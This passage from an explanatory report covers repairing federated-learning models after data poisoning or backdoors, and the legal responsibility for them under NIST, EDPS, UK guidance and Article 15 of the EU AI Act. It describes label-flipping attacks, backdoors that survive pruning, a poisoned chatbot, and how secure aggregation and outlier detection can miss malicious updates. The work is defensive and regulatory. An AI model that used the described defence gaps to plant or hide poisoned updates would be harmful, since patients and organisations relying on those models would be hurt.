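A server could also replay the training without the faulty client, using the updates it has stored. A small consortium needs little storage for this. Four hospitals that train a model with 1.7 million parameters for 100 rounds produce about 2.7 gigabytes of updates, at four bytes per parameter. Training the same model on 6,500 phones for 3,000 rounds produces about 130 terabytes. Stored updates are also a privacy risk, and a server that uses secure aggregation never receives them individually. The replay is only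 approximate, because the honest clients computed their updates from the contaminated model.

The server can also try to repair the finished model instead of undoing the training. One way is pruning, which removes the parts of a network that seem to carry a backdoor. Wei and colleagues tested a pruning method called CLP on models with backdoors and found that making the backdoor fail often enough took so much pruning that accuracy on normal images could drop drastically. The parts of the federated model that carried the backdoor were also statistically similar to the others, which made them hard to identify. They conclude that pruning alone may not work well in federated learning. Further training works better when the server knows the right answers, as in Ye and colleagues' repair of a chatbot.

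Approving a repaired model may take longer than any of this. A financial specialist told Kuo and colleagues that firms in regulated industries must approve each updated model and then monitor it, in case it does worse in use than in testing. In a federation, every member may have its own approval process. Until the last member approves the repaired model, some doctors will be using it while others still use the faulty one.

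A hospital also needs to know which version of the model produced each suggestion, or it can't find the patients to call back. Roszel proposes an approach called Know Your Model, in which developers keep detailed records of how they build a model. These records would help with a repair, provided the hospital also notes the version number next to every suggestion a doctor receives.

### Who answers for false data

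Roszel asks who is responsible if an AI system leads to a misdiagnosis. In a federation, it could be the hospital that supplied the wrong labels, the coordinator that failed to notice them, the company that sold the model or the doctor who followed it. Official documents only partly settle who is responsible.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks that the standards agency NIST approved in March 2025, is the main reference in the United States. NIST describes it as guidance, not regulation, and says it covers federated learning and the limits of some existing defences. According to the OECD, it classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge.

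Someone who relabels dogs as cats on a few phones is attacking a predictive system during training. The attacker wants to damage the model's integrity by causing particular mistakes, not to make it useless. This requires control of the labels on some clients but no knowledge of the model. Describing attacks this way helps organisations report incidents in the same terms, but it doesn't determine who must pay for the damage. Errors by a careless annotator don't fit the scheme because there is no attacker.

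The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) explains why quality control is harder in a federation. When data are held centrally, a developer can check whether each source is complete, credible and up to date, and compare the sources with each other. In a federation, nobody can compare the sources or examine the whole dataset, and it may be difficult to judge whether a source is credible.

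The paper suggests several substitutes, some of which could disadvantage unusual clients. One is to give more weight to clients whose data are statistically similar to everyone else's. Another is to test whether adding a client's model improves the global model's predictions, which will undervalue a hospital with rare patients if the test data contain none of them. A safer recommendation is to ensure that every site extracts, converts and samples its data correctly and consistently, which can prevent honest mistakes without penalising unusual clients.

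According to the European Union paper, detecting outliers can also usually mitigate data poisoning. The experiments with label flipping and harmful chatbot training give less reason for confidence, since some poisoned updates look ordinary and some honest ones look like outliers. The paper's assessment of phones is more cautious because their owners generally lack the expertise and resources to secure them.

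Under EU data protection law, the controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, remains responsible for them even if they never leave its computers. The paper distinguishes this duty from whether the data are good enough for training. A wrong diagnosis in one patient's record is a problem for that patient even if, as one label among 100,000, it has no noticeable effect on the model. Anonymisation may make individual records inaccurate and still leave a dataset good enough to train on. If a patient gets her record corrected, the model trained on the old one stays the same until someone retrains it.

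In November 2025, the EDPS issued more general guidance on managing the risks of AI (EDPS, 2025). It pairs specific risks to fairness, accuracy, data minimisation and security with technical measures that controllers can take. The EDPS says it issued the guidance as a data protection authority, not in its separate role under the EU's AI Act, so following the guidance does not by itself show that an institution complies with the Act.

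### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act is the only one of these texts that makes protection against data poisoning a specific legal duty. Article 15 requires AI systems the Act classes as high-risk to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for as long as they are in use. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems should withstand errors, inconsistencies and faults, and their protection should include measures against data and model poisoning.

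Nobody has to comply with Article 15 of the EU AI Act yet. According to the version of the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as some systems for hiring or credit scoring. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under the laws in Annex I, including many medical devices. A keyboard that suggests words would probably not count as high-risk.

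The EU AI Act covers both honest mistakes and attacks, in different paragraphs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's output can change in unintended ways with or without an adversary, and that the cause may be the model, its training data or the inputs it receives later. A mistaken diagnosis code would fall under resilience to errors and faults, and deliberate label flipping under cybersecurity.

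Two details of the cybersecurity paragraph fit federated learning awkwardly. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but a malicious member of a federation has permission to take part in training. It also requires, where appropriate, measures against manipulation of the training data and doesn't say who the manipulator must be, so it probably covers such a member too. The second detail is that the paragraph uses "model poisoning" for tampering with ready-made components used in training, such as a pretrained model, while in federated learning research the term usually means that a client alters its update. A company that mistakes one meaning for the other could protect itself against only one of the two attacks.

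The provider is mainly responsible for meeting these requirements. This is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. It is fairly clear who the provider is when a software company sells a finished model, but eight hospitals that train a model together and each use it should agree in their contract who the provider is and what evidence the members must keep for it. Otherwise, the provider could be responsible for labels it has no right to inspect.

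In *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), Britain's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit advises organisations to assess whether an attacker could observe individual clients' updates or manipulate the model. If updates might expose personal information, organisations should combine federated learning with other privacy technologies. Secure aggregation would satisfy this advice, but it also hides the update of a client that manipulates the model.

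Some methods try to protect against both dangers, but many organisations can't simply install them. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data pipeline challenges of privacy preserving federated learning* (2024) mentioned FLTrust and EIFFeL among the promising defences, but added that practical software libraries did not yet include much of this research.
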